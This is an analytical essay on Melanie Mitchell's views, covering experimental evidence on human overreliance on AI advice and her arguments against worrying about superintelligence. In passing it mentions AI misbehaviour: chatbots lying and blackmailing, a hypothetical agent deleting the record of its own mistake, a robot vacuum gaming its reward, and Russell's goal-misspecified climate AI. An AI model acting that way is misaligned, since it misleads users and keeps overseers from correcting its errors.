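In the same experiment, students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for the others, so the aid helped overall. The students who had it thought that it announced about 81 per cent of events, when it actually announced 94 per cent. They relied on it too much, because they stopped looking at the gauges, even though they underestimated it. This is a good reason to be careful with surveys that ask people whether they trust AI, because the answers may not predict what people do.

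Professionals did no better on a similar test. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a study of pilots on simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Although the researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of an engine fire, nearly all of them shut down an engine when the computer gave a false fire warning. Afterwards, the same pilots said the computer's message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

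Skitka suggested that people save effort when they can, work less hard when they share a job, and defer to a computer as an authority. Alberdi (2009) warns that the word "over-reliance" can mislead because it suggests a fault in the user that training would correct, but several different mechanisms can produce the same error. For example, a pilot who is busy with something else may miss a warning light without having any view about the computer's reliability.

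### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in which 44 doctors each diagnosed six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's suggestions. For half the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. About 70 per cent of the 44 consulted the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

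Doctors who received only sound suggestions from ChatGPT scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3 per cent. The errors affected only half the cases, so the drop on those cases was probably about twice as large. The trial shows that doctors reason worse with wrong advice than with right advice, even when trained to question it. But because both groups had ChatGPT's help, it can't show whether they would have done better with no AI.

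*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment on mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues in which the drop was much larger. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to give the product a good record. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists coped better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

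The product did not exist, and its errors were common enough that a hospital would probably have noticed them. Results can be very different when a real system makes its own mistakes. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial of a program that helps pathologists read lung tissue. The program was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and a pathologist did harm by adopting its error in only 12 of those.

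One obvious protection is for the system to cite sources that users can check. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this on 46 doctors working in dermatology. Each doctor answered 16 questions alone, then saw the answers and sources given by a system called CORA, judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

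The sources also made some wrong answers more persuasive. In 48 decisions, the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong. When none of the sources seemed to support CORA's answer, doctors kept their own answer 23 times out of 25. When at least one source did, they kept it only 8 times out of 23. These numbers are small, and the experimenters didn't assign the supportive sources at random, so the most plausible errors may simply have been the ones with the most plausible sources. Still, citing sources evidently doesn't protect readers who misread them.

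### What users think a language model knows

Many people ask language models about subjects they don't know, so they can't compare the answers with their own training as doctors can. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well such people can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. They showed 301 people a model's answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions, usually with an explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o.

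A model assigns a probability to its own answer, but users normally can't see it. Steyvers and colleagues compared this probability with people's judgements by measuring how often a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Someone who can't tell right answers from wrong ones would score about 50 per cent. The models' probabilities scored 75 to 78 per cent, but people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only about 59 or 60 per cent. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about their reliability that their explanations didn't convey.

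Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. On the multiple-choice questions, people chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. On the questions where they chose a different answer, they were right 33 per cent of the time and the model was right 39 per cent of the time. Disagreeing with the model didn't help them, because they didn't know enough to tell when to disagree.

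People also overestimated how accurate the models were, which UC Irvine (2025) emphasised in its summary. This is weaker evidence of overtrust than it sounds, because the researchers chose questions that covered the whole range of the models' confidence, so the models got only 50 to 63 per cent right. Anyone who expected the models to be as accurate as usual would have guessed too high. But the choice of questions can't explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

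Steyvers and colleagues also had the models include "I am not sure" or "I am somewhat sure" in their explanations. When they selected the responses in which this wording matched the model's hidden probability, participants' confidence was considerably closer to the models' actual accuracy. Participants' own answers did not improve, since knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't give them a better one. Outside an experiment, though, people can look up an answer they doubt.

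People may also be less willing to admit that they don't know something when they can consult AI. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this with 3,132 people. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, because the language model used in the experiments got nearly all of these wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for people who could consult it.

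In an experiment that also recorded confidence, access to AI raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 while the share of correct answers fell from 28 to 10 per cent. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. With this incentive, people who had access to AI consulted it slightly less often and got 17 per cent right, still much less than the 33 per cent for people without AI.

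Marcoccia and colleagues make clear that they deliberately used a chatbot that would do badly on the questions. They wanted to separate the effect of having an answer from the effect of having a good one, and stronger models often got most of the questions right. People who had found chatbots reliable on other subjects had no particular reason to expect this one to fail on films. The experiment still shows that a ready answer can make people forget how little they know, and that financial incentives only partly correct this.

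Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, randomised whether the AI was right, which makes it possible to work out when using it pays. In three experiments, 1,372 people solved puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind tends to be wrong. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 points higher than without AI when the AI was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. If the AI is right with probability p, the average effect in points is:

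25p − 15(1 − p)

This is positive whenever p is above 15/40, or 37.5 per cent. So if the two effects stayed the same size, people could gain even from an AI that was wrong more than half the time, and they would gain more if they could recognise its errors. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) reports that people overruled wrong advice far more often when they were paid for accuracy and told immediately whether each answer was right, though wrong advice still lowered their accuracy. The article also says that deferring to AI can be entirely rational where it is more accurate than people.

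### People who trust AI too little

Mitchell's op-ed warns about trusting AI too much, but people can also trust algorithms too little. In 2015 the psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey called this "algorithm aversion". They had people choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less willing to rely on it, even when they had also seen it forecast more accurately than the human.

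Doctors can also rely too much on AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found descriptions of over-reliance and similar biases in ten of them. Other studies reported clinicians who dismissed alerts or lost trust sharply after seeing an error, even though the system was performing as well as expected. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* cites a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists who relied little on AI and mostly on themselves. Its own participants, who were mainly nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations.

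In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, doctors gave up a correct answer for CORA's wrong one 17 times. In 171 decisions where the doctor was wrong at first and CORA was right, they failed to adopt its answer 61 times. On these counts, doctors missed more than three times as many correct answers by trusting CORA too little as by trusting it too much. CORA was right in about 87.5 per cent of the decisions, so a doctor who copied every answer would have done better than the doctors did by using their judgement (82.6 per cent).

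This result counts against the view that scepticism is always the safe choice. It doesn't mean that doctors should copy the AI's answers, because the questions were multiple-choice and a wrong treatment can do far more harm than a missed chance to improve on a reasonable one.

Other medical studies have found that people using AI do worse than the AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 1,298 members of the public did worse on ten medical scenarios with a language model's help than the model did alone. People may trust the model too little, but they may also leave out details it needs.

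On the whole, the experiments support the view that people have trouble telling good AI advice from bad, which differs from Mitchell's premise that they trust AI too much. People follow AI into errors they could have avoided, but they also reject good advice. The uneven abilities of today's models make it harder to tell which advice is good.

### Invented cases and inattentive drivers

Courts have produced the best public record of people relying on AI without checking it. In 2023 a judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). The legal researcher Damien Charlotin now keeps a database of court decisions involving AI fabrications. With some exceptions, he includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on the made-up material. The database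 held 712 cases in December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*) and 2,334 by November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). A separate British tracker had reached 100 confirmed or suspected cases by October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

Most of the people involved were representing themselves, but the database also includes lawyers, judges and an arbitrator. In April 2026 a Quebec court annulled the arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that didn't exist.

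These cases clearly meet the standard for overtrust, because anyone can look up a citation in a minute or two and the penalty for an invented one can be severe. They don't show how common the problem is, because nobody knows how many people used AI for a court filing and checked it properly, or how many invented citations judges missed. Charlotin told Robert that he didn't think there were that many cases, "all things considered".

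The numbers have also started to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools. If he is right, the fall is little evidence of a change in trust, because lawyers who check no more carefully than before will still file fewer invented cases if their software invents fewer. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, notes that the problem had persisted despite court orders, formal ethics opinions and training courses. Hicks points out that AI also produces arguments that subtly hurt the client, which a lawyer can't find by checking whether a case exists.

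Driver assistance is the closest example of Mitchell's fear about autonomy. A system such as Tesla's Autopilot steers, brakes and keeps its distance, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. In April 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration closed an investigation of Autopilot after reviewing 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. In 59 crashes, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds. The agency linked foreseeable misuse of the system to at least 13 fatal crashes.

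The agency also found that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive and that its name could lead them to expect more than it could do. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings, and the agency then opened another inquiry into whether the recall had worked. In August 2025 a Florida jury held Tesla partly responsible for a woman's death in a 2019 crash. The driver had taken his eyes off the road to look for a dropped phone while Autopilot was on, and he testified that he had trusted the technology too much.

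A count of crashes can't show whether these cars would have crashed less often without Autopilot. But even with Autopilot on, the drivers could have kept watching the road, as the manual instructed. People find it hard to watch closely when almost nothing goes wrong. Narayanan told Mitchell's audience that airline pilots are often briefly confused when they suddenly have to take over from an autopilot, and that the same problem was appearing in self-driving cars.

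### When a better system lets more errors through

If people check a system less as it improves, more errors can slip past them even though the system makes fewer. Suppose a company's AI assistant gives 10,000 answers a month. The first version is right 95 per cent of the time, and wary staff catch 80 per cent of its errors, so they miss 100 a month. The second version is right 98 per cent of the time, but the staff relax and catch only 40 per cent of its errors, so they miss 120.

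| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 98% |
| Errors per 10,000 answers | 500 | 200 |
| Share of errors that staff catch | 80% | 40% |
| Errors caught | 400 | 80 |
| Undetected errors | 100 | 120 |

The second version makes 300 fewer errors, but the staff miss 20 more than before. In general, if e is the error rate and c is the share of errors that users catch, the number of undetected errors in N answers is N × e × (1 − c). The upgrade multiplied the error rate by 0.4 but tripled the share of errors that the staff missed, from 20 to 60 per cent, so the number of undetected errors was multiplied by 0.4 × 3 = 1.2.

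The effect reverses if the staff catch more than half of the second version's 200 errors, because fewer than 100 then get through. It also reverses if they still catch only 40 per cent but accuracy rises above about 98.3 per cent. Above 99 per cent, the system makes fewer than 100 errors in total, so the company is better off than with the first version even if nobody checks. The danger is therefore greatest at intermediate levels of accuracy, where people stop checking a system that still makes too many errors to go unchecked.

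The catch rates are invented, and the result depends on them. To find real ones, researchers would have to follow the same users while a system improved. The effect isn't inevitable, since the aid made Skitka's students miss more of the unannounced events but still improved their overall results. The example also counts every error as equally bad and leaves out the time staff save by checking less. On the other hand, people tend to use a better system for more things, so the total number of undetected errors can rise even when the rate falls.

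### Models that guess and agents that act

How much checking a model's answers need depends partly on how often it guesses instead of declining to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, guessed on 59 per cent of the questions it could not answer correctly. The firm's October figures were 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

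The firm calls this the "hallucination rate", but it is measured only over the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, not over all its answers. A model that answers 90 questions out of 100 correctly and gives wrong answers to 59 per cent of the rest makes about six errors. Another that answers 60 correctly and gives wrong answers to 4 per cent of the rest makes one or two, but leaves about 38 questions unanswered. Which model is more useful depends on whether the user cares more about getting an answer or about being able to trust it.

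The difference between the models matters as much for trust as the rates themselves. A regular user of Argon learns that it nearly always responds "I don't know" when it lacks the answer. If she switches to Astra and keeps the same habits, she will mistake many guesses for knowledge. Experiments by Steyvers and colleagues suggest that she won't be able to tell the two apart from the writing.

Trusting a personal agent too much can do more harm because it acts on the user's behalf. On 2 December 2026, according to Fortune, OpenAI opened its agents, called Dots, to people who pay $20 a month. A Dot can browse the web, send email and buy things through the accounts its user connects. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Meta's rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half.

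These numbers show that people are giving AI more autonomy, as Mitchell predicted, but not whether they are giving it too much. That depends on what users let the agents do and how often the agents get it wrong. Even a low error rate produces many mistakes when agents are widely used. If 10 million agents each took 20 actions a day and made a mistake once in a thousand actions, they would make 200,000 mistakes a day, not counting any caused by prompt injection.

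Agents also change when people can check for mistakes. Someone who asks a chatbot which flight to book can notice a wrong date before she pays. If an agent books the flight, she may not find out until the confirmation email arrives or she gets to the airport. A company can have the agent ask for approval first, but a user who has approved a hundred sensible purchases may approve the next one without reading it. Skitka's students followed most of the wrong instructions they received, even though they had the correct readings in front of them.

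## What does Mitchell think about superintelligence?

In her 2018 op-ed, Mitchell concluded that overtrust is a worse danger than superintelligence. That conclusion depends on her view of superintelligence as well as on how people treat existing machines, but the op-ed hardly discusses superintelligence. Her later writing gives two reasons not to worry about it: superintelligent machines are a very long way off, and the machine in the frightening stories, which is brilliant but has no common sense, couldn't exist. She has become less confident in the first reason but still believes the second, though she has said from the start that she can't prove it.

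### Hofstadter's terror

Mitchell's 2019 book opens with a meeting at Google in May 2014, which she attended with Douglas Hofstadter, her old supervisor. He told the group of about twenty engineers who had gathered to hear him that he was terrified. Several of them had gone into AI because of his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

He feared that intelligence, creativity and emotions would be too easy to produce, and that what he valued most in humanity would prove to be a "bag of tricks", Mitchell explains in a passage that Goodreads' *Artificial Intelligence Quotes* reproduces. He wasn't afraid that machines would turn on people.

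Two programs had led him to this. In 1979 he had guessed that only a generally intelligent program could beat everyone at chess, but Deep Blue, which could do nothing but play chess, proved him wrong. The other program was EMI, which the composer David Cope had written to produce music in the style of the great composers. SuperSummary's *Artificial Intelligence*, a study guide to the book, reports that expert listeners mistook one of EMI's pieces for real Chopin.

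Mitchell worries that a program without understanding will fail when we rely on it. Hofstadter had almost the reverse fear, that such a program might work well, which would mean that understanding matters less than he had always believed.

The engineers seemed puzzled by his distress, and several of them expected human-level AI within thirty years. Mitchell had thought it wouldn't come within a century. She had read the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who predicts a "Singularity" when AI exceeds human intelligence and irreversibly changes human life, and had found most of what she read ridiculous. But she respected some of the people in the room, and their confidence made her wonder whether she had underestimated AI at the time.

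In a 2022 podcast interview, Mitchell explained why Kurzweil had worried her less than he worried Hofstadter. His argument relied on the exponential growth of computer hardware, while people's knowledge of how intelligence works was growing much more slowly. That is a fair objection, but it assumes that engineers must understand intelligence before they can build it. Much of the progress since then has come from larger networks and more data, without that understanding.

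### What the book concludes

Near the end of the book, Mitchell writes that superintelligence should be "far down the list" of near-term worries. She is most worried "in the short term" that we will give AI systems too much autonomy without being fully aware of their limitations.

The op-ed had made the same claim without a time limit. The book's version is easier to defend but rules out less, since someone could accept it and still think superintelligence is the greatest danger of the century.

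*Ten Years Away*, Kassan's review for Skeptic magazine, quotes Mitchell's final chapter, where she writes, "I don't believe that machine 'superintelligence' is anywhere on the horizon," but doesn't specify a time span.

Other passages leave more room for doubt. Mitchell quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that "we had better be quite sure" that the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really want. People who worry about superintelligence often start from that warning. She also says no one knows whether a lack of humanlike understanding inevitably makes AI brittle and open to attack, although in the op-ed a year earlier she had said that it does.

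### The reply to Russell and Bostrom

In October 2019, the month her book came out, Mitchell argued against worrying about superintelligence in a New York Times article, *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*. She was responding to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of a widely used AI textbook, who had just made the case for worrying in the same newspaper and in his book *Human Compatible*.

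Russell asks us to imagine a superintelligent system that controls the climate. We tell it to bring carbon dioxide back to preindustrial levels, and it decides to do this by reducing the human population to zero. He concludes that if we give the wrong objective to a machine more intelligent than us, "we lose". He builds on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who considers catastrophe a plausible default outcome of creating such a machine. Both think the stakes are high enough to justify preparing now, even if the chance that anyone will build one soon is small.

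Mitchell thinks this superintelligent machine combines qualities that don't go together. By Bostrom's definition, it surpasses us in "general wisdom and social skills", yet it can't see that people would object to its plan. It is as flexible as a human mind but keeps the speed, precision and programmability of a computer.

Mitchell argues that human intelligence is a strongly integrated system, in which emotions, desires and a sense of self can't easily be separated from the rest. If people ever build a generally intelligent machine, she thinks its goals will likewise develop along with its other qualities as it lives in human society, so engineers won't be able simply to insert them. She also argues that general intelligence can't exist without common sense, values and social judgement, so these will temper how the machine pursues its goals. She even suggests that our supposed weaknesses,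 such as irrational biases, may be part of what makes us generally intelligent. She writes that she "can't prove it" but believes this applies both to people and to any machine that operates in our world.

She illustrates this with a passage from *Gödel, Escher, Bach* in which Hofstadter asks whether a thinking computer will be able to add fast, and answers "perhaps not". Your neurons constantly do fancy calculations, but you can't use that ability to add up a grocery bill because your conscious mind has no access to your neurons. A thinking computer might also have no access to its own circuits.

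That may be true of the circuits, but it is less reassuring than Mitchell suggests. People who can't add fast use calculators, and AI models already write and run short programs when they need exact answers. A machine that thought as flexibly as a person and could also run a program in a fraction of a second would still have most of a computer's advantages.

### Two claims that need separating

Mitchell mentions in passing that generally intelligent AI will take "many decades, if not centuries". This estimate is independent of her argument that intelligence is an integrated whole. Human-level AI could arrive next year with sound values, because values come with intelligence, or in 2300 with none.

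An example with invented numbers shows why the difference matters. Suppose someone sees a 5 per cent chance that a superintelligence will be built in the next thirty years, and a 20 per cent chance that such a machine, if built, would pursue its goal without regard for what people value. Multiplying the two gives a 1 per cent chance that Russell's machine will exist by then. If rapid progress persuades her to raise the first figure to 50 per cent, the result rises to 10 per cent, although she has learned nothing new about how such a machine would behave.

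In 2019 Mitchell could rely on both numbers being small. If she gives up the claim about time, her argument depends entirely on q being small, which she says she can't prove.

Her argument about q also uses "common sense" to mean both knowing what people value and caring about it. A machine with better social skills than ours would surely know that people want to live, but her argument requires it to care as well. Mitchell thinks it would, because its values would grow out of human society as ours do. Her critics reply that a machine could know what we value and be indifferent to it.

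### Four fallacies

Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, asks why AI researchers keep expecting too much too soon. The field has alternated between "springs" of optimism and funding and "winters" of disappointment. When she finished her doctorate in 1990, during a winter, someone advised her not to use the term "artificial intelligence" in job applications. She puts much of the overconfidence down to four fallacies:

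1. **Narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence.** When a machine does one amazing thing, people call it a first step towards general AI. The engineer Stuart Dreyfus compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.
2. **Easy things are easy and hard things are hard.** DeepMind's researchers described Go as one of the most challenging of domains, but it is challenging for people. Charades, which children can play, takes acting, language and a sense of what others are thinking, and no AI system of 2021 came close to it.
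3. **Wishful mnemonics.** In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott criticised programmers who gave part of a program a name like UNDERSTAND. He told them to call it G0034 instead, and then see whether they could convince anyone that G0034 understood anything. Mitchell extends this to machine "learning" and to tests with names like "General Language Understanding Evaluation".
4. **Intelligence is all in the brain.** Many researchers assume that a machine needs only the brain's computing power and the right software. Mitchell cites evidence that thinking also depends on the body. For example, many of our abstract concepts seem to rest on physical ones, as everyday metaphors show.

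The first three give reasons to think human-level AI is further off than it looks, but they have no bearing on how it would behave. Only the fourth applies to Russell's machine. Mitchell says that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the assumption that intelligence could be purely rational, and that this assumption leads to "lurid predictions" about superintelligence.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because psychologists and neuroscientists study people and other animals, whose intelligence evolved in bodies that had to eat and avoid danger. Their findings can show that emotion and reason are entangled in us, but not that they must be in everything that reasons.

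Mitchell's wording is more careful here than in 2019. She writes that it is "not at all clear" that these attributes can be separated, and her open questions include how far they can be. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* was also the title of a workshop talk in which she listed five fallacies instead of four. According to the workshop's report, *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), it would be too hasty to dismiss our biases as quirks of human design, since any generally intelligent system might need them to some degree.

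That is plausible for some biases, since any mind with limited time has to take shortcuts, and shortcuts sometimes mislead. But it doesn't follow that every mind has to be fond of people, and our protection would depend on that fondness.

Mitchell reports surveys from 2016 and 2018 in which the median AI researcher gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by some point between 2040 and 2060. She gives no date of her own in this paper, and says that such predictions reflect our biases and our poor understanding of intelligence. She also thought the cycle of AI springs and winters was likely to continue, though five years later the next winter has not arrived.

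### What she conceded in conversation

Mitchell expressed more of her doubts in *Existential risk from AI* (Harris, 2021). Jeremie Harris, who hosts a data science podcast and worries about superintelligence himself, put the opposing arguments to her one at a time in April 2021.

Mitchell at first rejected Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. "I just don't believe that at all," she said, and she called Russell's climate example crazy.

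Harris answered that the danger could be subtler. A machine might find a clever solution whose harm nobody foresaw, just as King Midas didn't foresee that his touch would turn his family to gold. Mitchell called this "a good counter-argument to what I'm saying" and offered Bitcoin as an example. Its inventors wanted to decentralise currency, and she doubted that they foresaw the environmental damage from mining it. But she added that machines with no intelligence can already cause this kind of harm, as in stock market flash crashes.

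She seems not to have noticed how much she conceded here. Bitcoin's inventors had common sense, emotions and a human upbringing, yet she said a side effect of their invention could be contributing to an existential threat. If so, a superintelligence with common sense could also do great harm by accident, a possibility her objection to Russell's machine doesn't address.

Mitchell also believes a machine would have to grow up in a culture, as children do, to become generally intelligent, and that it would absorb values along the way. Harris suggested that sociopaths might be a counterexample, and named Hitler, who was presumably very bright. Mitchell replied that even a sociopath has some emotion and social life. She is probably right, but her reply supports Harris's point, because it implies that someone can have everything she thinks intelligence requires and still be extremely dangerous.

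When he asked whether a badly raised superintelligence could threaten humanity's existence, she said it was possible. She wouldn't rule out such a risk from any technology, but she saw this one as "a very distant kind of risk" and preferred to focus on nearer ones, such as faked media, biased systems and autonomous weapons. She also said "Maybe I'm wrong" about whether intelligence can be separated from the human traits that accompany it.

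Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor have a bet on whether a machine will pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2029. Expert judges would question the machine for hours while it tries to pass for a person. Melanie Mitchell said she would be very surprised if a system passed, and more inclined to credit it with some general intelligence.

### Teaching values to machines

In December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, Mitchell wrote about alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act on human goals and values. Her Quanta Magazine essay, *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, describes a programmer who wanted his robot vacuum to stop bumping into furniture. He rewarded it for speed and penalised it whenever its front bumper hit something, so it learned to drive backwards.

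Mitchell accepts that making machines understand the intent behind our instructions is an important problem. She is much less sympathetic to the community that studies this problem as a threat to human survival, and writes that to many outsiders the community looks "something like a religion".

Instead of inserting goals into a machine, some alignment researchers hoped to use inverse reinforcement learning, in which the machine infers what people want by observing what they do. Researchers had used related methods to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, by having people watch pairs of short clips and choose the better attempt. Mitchell doubted that this would work for kindness or truthfulness. We want an AI assistant to tell the truth, for example, but not to reveal secrets or insult people. She thinks a machine must grasp humanlike concepts before anyone can teach it ethical ones, so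 in her view alignment has to wait until AI gets past the barrier of meaning.

She then repeats her objection to Russell and Bostrom, and concludes that without a better theory of intelligence "we cannot even define the problem, much less find a solution". If she is right, that seems a reason to start early, because a solution that first needs a new science could take a very long time. She quotes Russell's remark that when to worry depends on how long a solution will take as well as on when the problem will occur.

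The vacuum cleaner example shows that people can give a simple machine a goal that differs from what they meant. Mitchell thinks this could not happen in the same way with a generally intelligent machine, but she doesn't say at what point between the two kinds of machine it would stop happening.

### The Munk Debate

Mitchell had already debated Russell on the podcast of the Munk Debates, a Canadian series. On 22 June 2023 she debated live in Toronto on the resolution that AI research and development "poses an existential threat". According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*, she and Yann LeCun opposed it, while the physicist Max Tegmark and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio supported it.

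In an interview the moderator recorded with her beforehand (The Hub, 2023), Mitchell said she couldn't possibly know what AI would be like in 500 years, but that present systems had no desires or agency of their own. She thought somebody misusing AI was "the only plausible one" of the scenarios her opponents might raise, and she didn't believe that one either. She doubted that AI would give people a new way to destroy humanity, and thought a complex society's layers of institutions and technology would protect it from sudden shocks.

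Two years earlier she had been gloomier on both points. When Harris asked whether malicious people with ever better technology might plausibly cause something really disastrous eventually, she answered "Absolutely". When he asked whether society would adapt in time, she said it wouldn't and had already shown that it couldn't. By 2023 she was "very optimistic" about governments' attempts to regulate AI. These views are compatible, since a society may be too slow to prevent a disaster but still strong enough to survive it. But her case against an existential threat now relied on society's resilience, for which she offered little evidence.

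Her arguments were stronger when she corrected exaggerated stories. The New York Times had reported that GPT-4 hired a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and lied to him. Mitchell looked into it and found that a person had suggested using such a worker and had typed everything in. GPT-4 couldn't access the web. Her correction was right about GPT-4, but it didn't rule out such behavior in later systems.

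In *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, von Wendt (2023) understood Mitchell to consider the probability of an existential risk negligible and superintelligence impossible in the foreseeable future. He understood LeCun to think superintelligence possible but to expect people to keep it under control. Von Wendt describes himself as heavily biased towards the resolution, so his account needs some caution. The audience's support for the resolution fell from 67 to 64 per cent, but the voting system had broken down and people had to vote by email afterwards, so a change that small means very little.

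If von Wendt understood her correctly, Mitchell was firmer on stage than she had been with Harris, though this may have had more to do with the debate format than with her views.

### Hofstadter changes his mind

Hofstadter moved the other way that summer. For years he had expected true machine intelligence to require something about as complex as a human brain, with a similar abstract organisation. After ChatGPT and GPT-4, he said in an interview that his core beliefs were collapsing and that he feared AI would soon eclipse humanity. He had given little hint of this in his articles for the public, although Mitchell's book shows that he had long been anxious.

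Hofstadter taught Mitchell much of her approach to intelligence, and her op-ed against Russell ended with his argument about adding fast. Yet they saw the same systems and drew nearly opposite conclusions. Mitchell had known about his fears since at least 2014 but didn't come to share them. Their shared theory of the mind evidently doesn't settle whether machines like these could surpass us.

### Misbehaving chatbots and a "normal" technology

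By 2025 people were arguing about real systems as well as imagined ones. In July Mitchell published the last of her columns for the journal Science, on why chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude were "misbehaving in all kinds of ways". She announced it in a newsletter post with "Lying, gaslighting, & blackmailing" in the title. She therefore accepted that the behaviour was real and needed explaining.

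Mitchell objects to the way people describe AI. In March 2026 she told Riley that some of the most famous voices in AI were simply wrong. She complained that people call AI systems sentient, devious and scheming, and that politicians believe these claims and make policy based on them. She thought science fiction had primed us to take extreme scenarios more seriously than we perhaps should.

This is McDermott's old complaint, applied to people's fears instead of their hopes. The warning is useful because a word like "scheming" suggests a humanlike motive, and anyone who assumes one may predict the system's next action badly. A neutral name removes that assumption, but it doesn't make the system any safer. If an agent deletes the record of its own mistake, its owner doesn't know about the mistake, whether we call the process that led to the deletion "scheming" or "G0034".

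In The Yale Review three months later, Mitchell discusses an alternative to thinking of AI as an individual mind. Some scholars regard language models as a cultural and social technology, like writing, the printing press or the library, which gives people access to what others have learned. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal technology", meaning that it may transform society but will do so gradually.

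She blames the name "artificial intelligence" for some of the confusion. In the 1950s Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wanted to call the field "complex information processing", a name unlikely to make anyone think of a rebellious robot. She argues that such metaphors have practical effects. Microsoft's CEO, Satya Nadella, has defended training AI on copyrighted books by comparing it to a person who reads textbooks. His argument would not work if AI were compared to a library instead.

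Mitchell says metaphors also affect regulation. If we see AI as a tool, we might regulate it like new medical devices or car designs. If we see it as an agent that might go "rogue", we will want harsher measures, such as limiting the computing power used in training or requiring compelling evidence that a system won't deceive people. The contrast is less sharp than she makes it, because makers of many medical devices must show they are safe before selling them. A regulator who treats AI as a tool could therefore also demand compelling evidence.

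Many AI systems now send emails and spend money, which a library doesn't do, so the library comparison suits a chatbot that answers questions better than it suits an agent. Mitchell notes that the rise of agents has strengthened the image of AI as an individual mind, but she treats this mainly as a matter of how companies present agents.

### Is she ambivalent?

Mitchell has shown little sign of being drawn to the case for fearing superintelligence, and has argued against it in much the same terms since 2019. She is much less ambivalent than Hofstadter, whom her book describes as deeply ambivalent. He had devoted his life to understanding how a machine might think, yet dreaded that Google would succeed in building one.

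"Sceptical" is more accurate. She dislikes the label "AI sceptic", because she works in AI and expects a great deal from it, but she is plainly sceptical about this particular danger. Her case for that scepticism is weaker than it was. In 2021 her argument that intelligence comes as a package relied heavily on the body's role in intelligence. By March 2026 she was agnostic about whether intelligence needs a body, and attributed much of the generality of human intelligence to our social life. Her case now depends on the claim that a mind formed by human society would take on enough of our values to be safe, and Harris's questions had already exposed the weakness in that claim.

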